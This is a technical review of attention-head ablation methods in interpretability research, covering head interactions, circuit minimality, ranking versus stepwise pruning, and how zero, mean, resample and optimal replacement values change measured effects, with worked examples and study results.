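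Partial dependence on L0H1 fits the results better. Rai and Ganguly also restored L0H1's clean output in a corrupted run, which moved the outputs of the four later heads in the table by 1.19 to 1.45. Restoring L0H2 moved them by 0.85 to 0.90, yet L0H2's effect was close to additive with three of them and only 0.177 short of additive with L1H0. One head can therefore change another's output considerably without changing the second head's effect on the answer. The pairwise table has no error estimates, so its smallest differences may be noise.

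### Sycophancy heads and a score without direction

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) reports joint ablations of attention heads in Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model. The study was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. System prompts told the model to play a person who agrees out of warmth, for approval or to avoid conflict. The researchers then ablated heads and measured the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and grows as they move further apart in any direction.

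The pairs below come from prompts with the warm persona.

| Heads ablated | Joint change | Sum of separate changes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | 1.74 |
| L26H6 and L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 1.51 |
| L26H6 and L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 1.43 |
| L22H9 and L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.28 |
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.24 |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.16 |

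Jain and colleagues interpret the first three pairs as cooperating and the last three as backups for each other. But heads that do not interact at all could produce every ratio in the table. For small changes, KL divergence is roughly half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities. If ablating one head changes the logits by a, ablating the other changes them by b, and the two changes simply add, the joint divergence is about

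½Var(a + b) = ½Var(a) + ½Var(b) + Cov(a, b).

The covariance term accounts for the difference between the joint change and the sum. The ratio is 2 if the two ablations change the logits identically, and 0 if they change them by equal and opposite amounts. All six ratios lie between these limits.

Cancellation is also the most natural explanation for the lowest ratios. Ablating L22H10 and L22H11 together changed the output by 0.004, although ablating L22H11 alone changed it by 0.011. The two heads are in the same layer, so neither can receive the other's output. L18H5 could provide input to the two layer-22 heads it was paired with, but if they depended on it, the joint change would normally be about as large as the larger of the two separate changes. In both pairs it was smaller. A floor cannot explain why a second ablation would move the output back towards its original value.

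The group results need the same caution. Ablating the six highest-priority heads together changed the output by 0.006, while their individual effects sum to 0.032. For the top ten heads, the figures were 0.070 and 0.072. This close match does not show that the ten heads are additive, because the ratio of group effect to summed effects is 1 for additive heads only when their covariances cancel out. Repeating the ablations with a signed score, such as the logit of an agreeing answer minus that of a disagreeing one, would show whether the heads depend on each other or only have effects in opposite directions.

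*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* examines internal features rather than attention heads in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating two features together had about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three together had about 0.59 times the sum. Each triplet combined related features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features may have supplied input to the later ones. However, the ratios use the absolute size of standardised effects, so effects in opposite directions could lower them even if the features don't depend on each other.

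### When heads add

Singh and colleagues describe the induction heads in their small model as additive. The second layer had eight heads, of which Head 3 was the strongest. Accuracy was about 98% when Head 3 was the only working head in that layer, and also about 98% when Head 3 was ablated and the other seven were working, so the weaker heads together could make up for its loss. When the researchers trained models with only one working second-layer head, each of the eight could learn the task, although more slowly than the full set.

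The accuracies alone do not show that the effects are additive. Ablating Head 3 lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and so does ablating the other seven heads together. Ablating all eight should lower it by far more than the sum of 4 points, because only the first layer would remain, and that layer contributes almost nothing directly. Measured by accuracy, the two groups therefore look like an OR pair.

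The contributions of Head 3 and the other seven heads could still add in the logits. With two possible labels, a logit margin of 4 gives the correct one a probability of 98%, and a margin of 8 gives it 99.97%. If Head 3 and the other seven together each supplied a margin of 4, either would appear almost sufficient alone, even though their contributions added exactly. Accuracy flattens near 100% in much the same way. Measuring the margin with each group ablated, and with both ablated, would distinguish exact addition from real interaction.

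The effects of ablating two heads are most likely to add when neither head changes the other's relevant input, both contribute to the logits through nearly linear steps, and no later component responds to their removal. Being in the same layer guarantees only the first condition. Heads in different layers can meet it if the later head does not use what the earlier one writes. The effects of small ablations are also closer to additive, because even a curved function is almost linear over a short enough distance.

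The jet classifier shows that two heads' effects can be nearly additive even when one head feeds into the other. Restoring L1H3 changed the output of L3H3 by 0.754, so the later head does depend on the earlier one. Yet ablating both heads did 2.019 of damage, compared with 2.043 for the sum of their separate effects, so L3H3 kept about 96% of its effect without L1H3.

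## Does a head's importance carry over to a smaller circuit?

L3H3 kept its effect when Rai and Ganguly ablated one other head, but running the 26-head IOI circuit on its own means ablating the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small. A direct test of whether a head's importance carries over would measure the same heads in a series of nested circuits, with the model's weights fixed, and correlate the effects. No published study appears to have done this. Aghilar and colleagues' scores for every combination of ten IOI heads come closest, and the rest of the evidence is indirect.

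### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran three tests on their circuit. In the table, M is the full set of heads, C is the circuit, and R is any set of circuit heads that a researcher also ablates.

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | v(C) is close to v(M) |
| Completeness | v(C without R) is close to v(M without R), for every R |
| Minimality | for each head h in C, there is some R that leaves h with a large effect, positive or negative, in C without R |

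The circuit falls only 0.46 short of the full model on faithfulness, but a small gap is weak evidence about individual heads. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful. Ablating a head in one of them has no effect on the full model, because the other circuit still works, but it destroys the behaviour when the ablated circuit runs alone.

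Completeness catches this case, and it has a simple relation to the context shift. Write g(R) for the gap v(M without R) − v(C without R). For any circuit head h outside R,

e(h; M without R) − e(h; C without R) = g(R) − g(R ∪ {h}).

Both sides of the equation contain the same four scores, grouped differently, so a head's effect is the same in the model and the circuit exactly when ablating the head leaves the gap between their scores unchanged. If that gap is never larger than 0.1, a head's effects in the model and the circuit can differ by at most 0.2. Faithfulness measures only the gap with no circuit heads ablated, so it cannot show whether any given head's effect carries over.

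A 26-head circuit has about 67 million possible sets R. Wang and colleagues tested ten random sets, the set of heads in each role, and sets found by a greedy search for large gaps. The random sets and the roles gave small gaps, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score. The four greedy sets listed in their appendix each contain four to seven heads from several roles. If the worst set also has at most seven heads, then at some step in building it up, a head's effect in the model must have differed from its effect in the circuit by more than 0.37. That difference is larger than the whole-circuit effect of head 9.9, the strongest name-mover, which is 0.36.

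Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name-movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's. But when they ablated random sets of heads, or all the heads in a role, the full model's performance fell much less than the simpler circuit's. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the simpler circuit, even though effects carry over to it less well.

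Minimality is a much weaker requirement than completeness, because a head needs to have an effect in only one context, which the researcher chooses. In the imaginary model with two identical circuits, every head passes. Ablating one circuit makes each head in the other essential, even though ablating any single head changes nothing while both circuits work. So passing does not show that a head is needed in the full circuit.

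The test also ignores the direction of the effect. With 9.9 and 10.0 already ablated, ablating name-mover 9.6 raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 passes with this effect of −0.20, so passing does not show that the circuit needs it to favour "Mary". Two backups, 9.0 and 11.9, pass with effects of 0.04, about 1% of the full model's score. The minimality scores also can't be used to rank the heads, because Wang and colleagues measured different heads with different sets of other heads ablated. For example, they tested induction head 5.5 with the other three induction heads ablated, but 5.8 with the two negative name-movers ablated.

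### What the minimality scores show about context

The appendix omits the score needed for heads 9.9 and 10.0, but it includes all four scores for two other pairs of heads. Subtracting these scores gives each head's effect in the whole circuit and in the circuit without its partner.

| Head | Partner | Effect in the whole circuit | Effect with the partner ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 (negative) | 11.10 | −0.65 | −0.94 |
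| 11.10 (negative) | 10.7 | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| 4.11 (previous-token) | 2.2 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 2.2 (previous-token) | 4.11 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

All four effects keep their sign and their order, but their sizes change, by 0.29 for the negative name-movers and 0.10 for the previous-token heads. The larger change is consistent with copy suppression, since ablating 10.7 leaves more of "Mary" in the residual stream for 11.10 to suppress.

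For the larger groups, the appendix gives each head's effect only after all the other heads in its group have been ablated. If these effects did not depend on the rest of the group, they would add up to the joint damage from ablating the whole group together. The effects of the four S-inhibition heads sum to 2.26, close to their joint damage of 2.38, although shifts in opposite directions could also produce that agreement. The effects of the three duplicate-token heads sum to 2.81, but ablating all three does only 2.02 of damage, so at least one of them must matter more once others in the group are ablated.

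Removing several heads can also change the sign of another head's effect. Backup head 11.2 is harmful in the intact model, but it has a helpful effect of 0.42 in Wang and colleagues' circuit when the three name-movers and four other backups are ablated.

### Ranking once or measuring again after each cut

To find a small circuit, researchers can use one-shot ranking, in which they measure every head in the intact model and keep the highest-ranked heads. They can also use stepwise removal, in which they ablate the lowest-ranked head, measure the remaining heads again, and repeat. The two methods can keep different heads because a head's measured effect can change as others are ablated, and only stepwise removal takes this into account.

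Suppose an invented model has four heads. Head c adds 2 to the score and head d adds 0.5, regardless of which other heads are working. Heads a and b back each other up, so a alone adds 2, b alone adds 1.8, and both together add only 2.1. The full score is 4.6, and the smaller circuit will keep two heads.

| Head | Effect in the full model | Effect after cutting b |
|---|---|---|
| c | 2.0 | 2.0 |
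| d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| b | 0.1 | (cut) |

One-shot ranking cuts a and b, the two lowest heads in the first column. Their separate effects predict a loss of 0.4, but the score falls by 2.1, to 2.5. Stepwise removal cuts b first, then measures the remaining heads again. With b gone, cutting a would lower the score by 2.0, so stepwise removal cuts d instead, which leaves a score of 4.0. No other pair of heads gives a higher score.

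Stepwise removal can still keep the wrong heads, even if it measures effects again after each cut. Suppose r and s are an AND pair that adds 1 to the score only when both work, while x adds 0.8 and y adds 0.7 on their own. Cutting either r or s would lower the score by 1, so stepwise removal cuts y, then x, and ends with a score of 1. Keeping x and y instead would have given 1.5. The effects of r and s count the same contribution twice, and measuring again doesn't reveal this until one of them is cut.

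The main reason to rank heads only once is that it takes less computation. Ranking the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 145 model evaluations on the prompt set, while stepwise removal down to 26 heads takes about 10,000. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), an early paper on pruning heads, avoided searching over combinations by sorting all heads by a gradient-based score and removing them one by one in that order. This shows when the model's performance starts to fall, but it does not keep a backup head that was ranked low, because the order never changes.

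The order of the cuts also affects which circuit a stepwise search finds. If a and b had been equally good, either could have survived, depending on the order. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested this with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. They changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads within each layer, shuffling it between runs. On IOI, the resulting circuits averaged about 353 connections. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

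### Do separate and joint measurements pick the same heads?

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that a head's importance mostly did not carry over to a smaller circuit in five recent open models. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, they gave each model a record with a domain name and an IP address and asked it to copy one of them. To screen heads separately, they zero-ablated each head and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the answer. They then tested the top 50 by noising and denoising and kept 20, each of which affected this task more than it affected three control tasks. They compared this method with greedy joint selection, which keeps every chosen head ablated and adds whichever head causes the largest further fall.

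The two sets shared 12% to 20% of the heads that appeared in either one. Kadir and colleagues describe the sets as equally damaging, so a head's absence from one set is weak evidence that it does not matter.

Context explains only part of the difference. The greedy search stopped at ten heads or fewer, so its overlap with a set of 20 could not exceed 50%, and even sharing five of ten heads would give an overlap of only 20%. The screened heads also had to pass filters that the greedy search did not apply. But the greedy search could choose only from the 30 heads with the largest individual effects. A backup head that does nothing in the intact model would not be in that pool, so the experiment may understate how many heads become important only after others are ablated.

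Both methods also start from the intact model and ablate a few heads. They identify heads whose removal hurts performance, which may not be the heads that would work best with nearly everything else ablated.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives a clearer example of a ranking that fails under joint ablation. Ye trained small transformers, each with 16 heads and four MLPs, to reverse or sort lists of numbers, and tested them on longer lists than those used in training. Ye ranked each component twice, first by the size of the loss gradient at its weights and then by the accuracy lost when it alone was mean-ablated. Ye called components "Gradient Bloats" if they ranked at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if they ranked at least six places lower.

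| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Reversing | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top two Heroes ablated | 36.4 | 13.9 |
| Top two Bloats ablated | 10.1 | 25.4 |

On the sorting task, ablating the two components that looked dispensable one at a time did more damage than ablating the two that looked essential. The gradient ranking, which Ye treats as mistaken, better predicted the effect of ablating components together on this task. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points for the Bloats, so the reversal holds on average but not necessarily in every run.

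Ablating one Bloat in a sorting model lowered the score by 3.1 points on average, while ablating all the Bloats in a model lowered it by 43.8. The ten sorting models had 35 Bloats among their attention heads, or 3.5 each on average, so the separate losses in a model would sum to about 11 points, roughly a quarter of the joint loss. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average separate loss when it should use the sum. In one model, the joint loss of 14 points was less than twice the average separate loss of 9, so the Bloats there did not behave like backups. The scoring may also inflate the joint loss relative to the sum, because one wrong number makes a whole list count as wrong.

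Measuring heads one at a time works better when each head has a distinct role. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, studied prompts in which every sum is one too high (1+1=3, 2+2=5), so that the model should continue "3+3=" with 7. In Gemma-2 9B, they traced connections one head at a time and found six heads responsible for the extra one. Replacing the outputs of all six with those from ordinary sums reduced accuracy from 86% to 0%, while doing the same to six random heads changed little. Each head contributes a different part of the result. For example, one raises the logit of the next number up, and another raises the logits of all larger digits. Heads like these cannot easily replace each other, so each one's effect can be measured while the others are intact.

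The direction of an effect may carry over more reliably than its size. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) studies 180 models of two or three layers that could follow either a hierarchical or a linear rule. Heads that detect violations of the hierarchical rule made a model follow it more, and heads that match signs made a model follow it less. This held whether the researchers ablated one head at a time or attention throughout the model, though single ablations usually had weaker effects. But these models are far smaller than GPT-2 small, and ablating every head at once measures the heads' combined effect rather than one head's effect in a reduced model.

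### Pruning in many small steps, with retraining

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) has the largest comparison of one cut with many, covering four tasks in eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B. Its method removes connections instead of heads. In each round, it ranks the remaining connections by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, cuts up to 30% of them, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trains a small add-on to the weights until the circuit reproduces the original model's output. If accuracy or general language ability falls too far, it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

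Senthil Kumar then tried shorter methods of reaching the same number of connections. The table gives the median accuracy over the 32 combinations of task and model, grouped by the size of the final circuit.

| Route | 16 connections or fewer | 17 to 200 | More than 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual pruning | 0.965 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| Five cuts | 0.450 | 0.780 | 0.977 |
| One cut | 0.026 | 0.533 | 0.823 |
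| Random connections | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.479 |

For the smallest circuits, a ranking made in the intact model was almost useless, and five rounds of ranking recovered less than half of the accuracy. For circuits with more than 200 connections, five rounds did as well as gradual pruning. Context shifts would produce this pattern, since a smaller circuit differs more from the intact model used for the first ranking.

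But the experiment cannot isolate context shifts, because the weights change between cuts. Training can move a computation onto the surviving connections, so a connection may become important because the model learned to use it, rather than because the cuts revealed a role it already had. Gradual pruning also had more rounds of training, and its stopping point set the target size for the other routes. The results come from one random seed, and only seven of the 32 combinations ended with 16 connections or fewer.

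In another part of the study, which kept the weights fixed, measuring again helped little. The full method's circuits were on average 7.4 times smaller than those from the same stepwise search without training, and 8.1 times smaller than those from a search that ranked the fixed model's connections once and tried a range of cut-offs. These ratios imply that repeated ranking alone made circuits only about 9% smaller. Most of the benefit in this study came from retraining, though repeated ablation might have helped more than repeated ranking did, because gradient estimates can miss backups.

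Senthil Kumar's tests of the final circuits show that a component's individual importance depends on the size of the circuit around it. In circuits of up to eight connections, removing any one connection typically lowered accuracy by at least 0.05. In the much larger fixed-weight circuits with the same accuracy, the median share of connections whose removal had that large an effect was zero. Many of those connections presumably overlap in function with others, so removing one alone does little.

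Senthil Kumar tested every subset of the connections in each of 19 circuits that had 13 connections or fewer. Eleven had no smaller subset that kept the required accuracy, and he calls these exactly minimal. Wang and colleagues use "minimal" differently. Their test would accept a circuit that contains both halves of a backup pair, while the subset test would reject it because one half is enough. On IOI, the retrained GPT-2 small circuits kept all three name-movers but dropped three of the eight backups, which contribute little as long as the name-movers work.

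### Several circuits for one task

If many sets of heads are sufficient for a task, a head can be important in one small circuit and absent from another. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares the heads left in models pruned for a single task with heads that other researchers had identified by hand. Many of the documented heads were missing from the pruned models. One reason is that some documented circuits contain more heads than the task requires. In an eight-head circuit for acronyms, for example, two or three heads recover almost all of the performance. The paper also lists the replacement value and the order of ablation as possible reasons. Few undocumented heads survived the pruning, which the paper interprets as a sign that the most important heads did survive, but a pruned model could contain only documented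 heads and still lack the most important ones.

In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) build this kind of interchangeability into their definition of a circuit. A minimum sufficient head circuit is the smallest set of heads H for which the rest of the model, together with any K heads from H, recovers a chosen share of the lost performance. In their experiments on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, they set K to 10 and the required share to 25%. If H contains 20 heads, no single one is necessary in the full model, unless keeping more than ten of them hurts performance. But after ten have been removed, each of the remaining ten may be necessary.

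Any set H of exactly K heads meets the definition's formal condition, because restoring all of them restores the full model. A further property that Chowdhary and colleagues list, that the model should do badly without H, rules out these trivial sets. Their search cannot establish that every subset of ten heads is enough, because it samples ten random subsets at each step and a set of 20 heads has 184,756 subsets of that size. Its score is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the model's final-layer activations, so it shows whether the information is present, not whether the model uses it to answer.

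After finding one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. They zero-ablated everything outside each circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

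These figures overstate how freely heads can replace each other, because two circuits can share few connections and still use many of the same heads. The accuracy requirement was also loose, since any margin in favour of "Mary" counted as correct. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits trained only to give the right answer with circuits trained to match the model's full output. The least similar pair shared 6.4% of its connections in the first group and 34% in the second.

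They then narrowed the search to three connections: from the embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the values of one attention head, and from that head to the output. With everything else zero-ablated, this path still scored the right name higher on 86.7% of prompts. Cutting any one of the three in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. This looks like backup, which is strange for connections in series, because once the head no longer writes to the output directly, its value input can matter only through the few components that come after it.

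The head on this path is 10.7, one of the two negative name-movers. Its query and key inputs are ablated here, so it probably attends evenly to the whole prompt and lowers the logit of every name in it. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the logit of "John" falls more. Chen and colleagues conclude that their alternative circuits are already active during normal operation. But a path that works in isolation may do so for a reason that does not apply in the full model, where 10.7 attends mainly to "Mary" and lowers the logit of "Mary" more than that of "John".

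## How much of the difference comes from the replacement value?

Chen and colleagues isolated their three-connection path by setting everything else in GPT-2 small to zero. No ordinary prompt puts the model in that state, so the zeros, rather than the absence of the other components, may explain how head 10.7 behaved. The same doubt applies to any context shift, because in both contexts a researcher has replaced some outputs, and later layers respond to the replacements as well as to the loss of the originals.

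### What each replacement removes

A head's output on a prompt x is μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over a set of reference prompts and δ(x) is the part that varies with x. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses this split to compare zero ablation, which removes both parts, with mean ablation, which removes only δ(x).

Let V be the average squared length of δ(x). If the test prompts resemble the reference prompts, we can use the split to calculate the average distance between the head's original output and its replacement.

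| Replacement | What it leaves in | Average squared distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | nothing | V + ‖μ‖² |
| Mean | what the reference prompts have in common | V |
| Resample | what they have in common, plus details of another prompt | 2V |
| Optimal constant a* | whatever constant best preserves the model's predictions | V + ‖a* − μ‖² |

The mean is the constant closest to the head's usual outputs. Resample ablation instead uses an output the head produced on another prompt, which moves the output about 1.4 times as far as mean ablation does because the replacement varies too. However, the mean may be a value the head never produces. If a head writes "Mary" on half the prompts and "John" on the other half, its mean is a blend of the two names.

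A resampled output can also mislead later layers. In tests on neurons in a 32-billion-parameter model, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacement values from a counterfactual prompt lowered accuracy more than zeros or means did. The paper attributes this to such values pushing the model towards a wrong answer.

The information that mean ablation preserves depends on the prompts used to compute the mean. For example, a mean over IOI prompts preserves the information that a name is likely to come next, most of which would be lost with a mean over ordinary web text.

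### How a replacement can create a shift

Suppose two heads, g and h, each write either 1 or 3, depending on the prompt, with a mean of 2. A later component adds the two numbers and outputs how far the total exceeds 2, or 0 if it does not. On a prompt where both heads write 3, the output is 4.

| Replacement | Effect of h with g working | Effect of h with g ablated | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 | −2 |
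| Mean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Resample (average) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The contributions of g and h add exactly on every prompt, because the total never falls below 2 in normal use. Setting both heads to zero takes the total below 2, where the later component stops responding. Under zero ablation, h therefore loses two-thirds of its effect when g is ablated, which makes the two heads look partly dependent on each other.

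The zero-ablation result is still correct for a model that has lost both heads. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation to find out what happens when a group of heads is switched off completely. The result for g and h is misleading only as evidence of how they work together in the intact model.

### Why the problem can grow with more ablations

Each replacement displaces the residual stream, and the displacements add up. Zero ablation removes both a head's mean output and its deviation from that mean, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose the mean and the deviation each had length 1 for all 118 heads outside the IOI circuit. If the means all pointed the same way, removing the means would displace the stream by 118. If the deviations were independent, removing the deviations would displace it by only about 11, the square root of 118. This is an extreme case, because real means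 do not all align and real deviations are not independent. But it shows how zero and mean ablation can diverge as the circuit shrinks and more heads are ablated.

Resample ablation has a different problem. If each head's replacement comes from a different prompt, later layers receive a mix of head outputs from many prompts. If all the replacements come from one prompt, they are consistent with each other but together push the model toward that prompt's answer.

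Senthil Kumar found signs of this growth in his pruned circuits. He ablated each connection by giving it the value it has on a corrupted prompt. When he used mean values instead, two circuits for completing Python documentation fell to zero accuracy, one with 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and one with 512 in Llama-3.2-3B. Another 512-connection circuit, in Llama-3.2-1B, still scored 0.92. Circuits found without retraining were similarly sensitive when a comparable share of the model was ablated, and those that withstood the change generally left most connections in place. Some of the loss may come from the search, because it selected the circuits using one kind of replacement.

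The size of the displacement alone does not always explain the damage from ablating many components. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers that combine attention with another type of layer. They mean-ablated whole blocks, then repeated each ablation with the displacement's channels shuffled. The shuffled displacement has the same length and is added at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

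For single blocks in the smallest model, real and shuffled displacements did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for their average difference was −0.044 to 0.016 percentage points of accuracy, compared with average damage of 0.34 points. Removing all blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single ablations. Shuffled displacements compounded much less, so the joint damage depended on what the blocks computed. For adjacent pairs, however, shuffled displacements that stayed aligned with each other reproduced most of the excess, so joint damage above the sum is weaker evidence of interaction for those pairs.

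### Detecting unusual activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside a model's normal range. The paper calls these activations harmless if they leave later computation essentially unchanged and pernicious if they trigger behaviour the model does not normally show. A follow-up, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts. Researchers therefore know which interventions are pernicious and can use that knowledge to score detectors.

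It is hard to measure how far a replacement is from a component's normal activations. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a replacement if its Mahalanobis distance from the component's usual activations exceeds 2. This is the distance from their mean, scaled by how much they vary in each direction. An ordinary output drawn from a 64-dimensional normal distribution typically has a distance of about 8, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost every such output. The mean has a distance of 0 and would always pass, even if the component never produces it.

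### The constant that does least harm

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson proposed in 2024 that researchers choose the replacement by its consequences. Let M(x) be the intact model's prediction and M(x; a) its prediction with the component's output set to a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))],

where L measures the difference between two predictions and E is the average over prompts. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

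They argue that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information about the prompt, and it may also insert false or contradictory information, which they call spoofing. They want to measure only the harm from deletion. A constant deletes everything specific to the prompt because it is the same for every prompt, and the best constant minimizes spoofing. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do better. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses.

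Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. The paired-prompt method replaces a component's output with its output on a version of the prompt with unrelated names.

| Replacement | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with paired-prompt results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
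| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Paired prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, resample ablation nearly six times and mean ablation three times. The choice of replacement value also affected how good Wang and colleagues' circuit looked. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than theirs. Under the other replacements, searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than theirs.

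A head can contribute a lot even when the loss under optimal ablation is low, because the fitted constant can reproduce any part of its effect that is the same on every prompt, such as raising the logits of names in general.

The optimal constant also depends on which other components are ablated. For example, the model hardly uses a backup head while the name-movers are working but relies on it after they are ablated, so the best constant for that head can differ between the two cases. A researcher who refits the constant in each context therefore changes the replacement value along with the context. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoids this by fitting one vector per component in advance and reusing it throughout a circuit search, although the vector may no longer be optimal once other components are ablated.

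### Published circuits under different choices

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) shows how much these choices affect the scores of published circuits. The IOI circuit's score of 87% comes from ablating whole heads. Ablating the connections outside the circuit instead raised the score to nearly 150%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

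The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the means, and about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. Miller and colleagues suggest that a mean over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, while a larger sample averages them out. (A mean over a single prompt is the same as resample ablation.)

In a circuit that recalls which sport an athlete plays, switching from mean to resampled replacement values reduced the circuit's score to zero. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the opposite change greatly improved the circuit's score. Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement value partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can both decide to produce a name and choose the right one, while using a mean over IOI prompts tests only whether it can choose the right name.

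The distinction between heads and connections still matters in newer work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested circuits for copying sequences in five Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### When zero and mean ablation agree

If a component's mean output is close to zero, zero and mean ablation are almost the same intervention. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods by ablating individual units on grammatical tasks. The accuracy losses from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five models with mean activations near zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero. This is a reason for caution about zero-ablation results from GPT-2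 small, although the experiment did not ablate heads.

Other recent tests found close agreement between replacement values. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated groups of heads and MLPs in five models on six tasks, and the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.90 to 0.97. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on maths problems by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. Ye and colleagues found that ablating their six off-by-one heads reduced accuracy to 0% with zeros, means or outputs from ordinary sums, but because accuracy cannot fall below 0%, this result cannot show whether the effects differed in size.

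Two replacement values can give similar effects for a head but very different shifts between contexts, because a shift can be much smaller than the effects themselves. If a head's effect is 1.0 in one context and 0.9 in another, the shift is only 0.1, so changing the first effect by 10% could remove the shift or double it.

A 2026 forum post describes a much larger disagreement between zero ablation and mean ablation. Its author trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded when a word appeared for the second time. Setting the output of head 3 in that layer to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Ablating head 6 reduced a different feature's activation by about 30% under both methods.

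The author attributes the difference to the zeros taking the model outside its normal range. But the means came from the same 2,000 test sequences, which all contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals that something has been repeated, its mean would preserve that signal, and the feature would stay active even though it depends on the head. A mean over sequences without repetition would help distinguish the two explanations. The result is from one layer of one model and concerns a single head's effect rather than a context shift.

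### A bound on one head and a gap between two methods

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, approaches the problem mathematically. Ablating an early component changes what later heads read, so limiting the interaction requires a limit on how strongly those heads respond. Khemais derives one for a small change to a head's normalised input at a single earlier position j. Before multiplication by W_O, the head's output at position i changes by at most

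A_ij ( ‖W_V‖ + ‖v_j − o_i‖ · ‖W_K‖ · ‖q_i‖ / √d )

times the size of the input change. Here v_j is the value at position j, o_i is the attention-weighted average of the values, q_i is the query, W_K is the matrix that computes keys and d is the head's dimension. The first term covers changes in what the head copies, and the second covers changes in where it attends.

The bound held at all 12 places that Khemais tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but it was 12 to 111 times larger than the measured response. It covers one position in one layer, and Khemais does not extend it through the layers between two distant components. It therefore gives no limit yet on how far ablating one head could shift the effect of a head several layers later.

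Khemais also compared patching with ablation on five pairs of IOI prompts in the same model. For each pair, a search found six heads or MLPs that recovered 67–100% of the difference in score when their activations were copied from one prompt into the other. Khemais then set the same components to zero on the first prompt. On a scale where full recovery is 1, the effects of copying and zeroing differed by 0.224 to 0.852.

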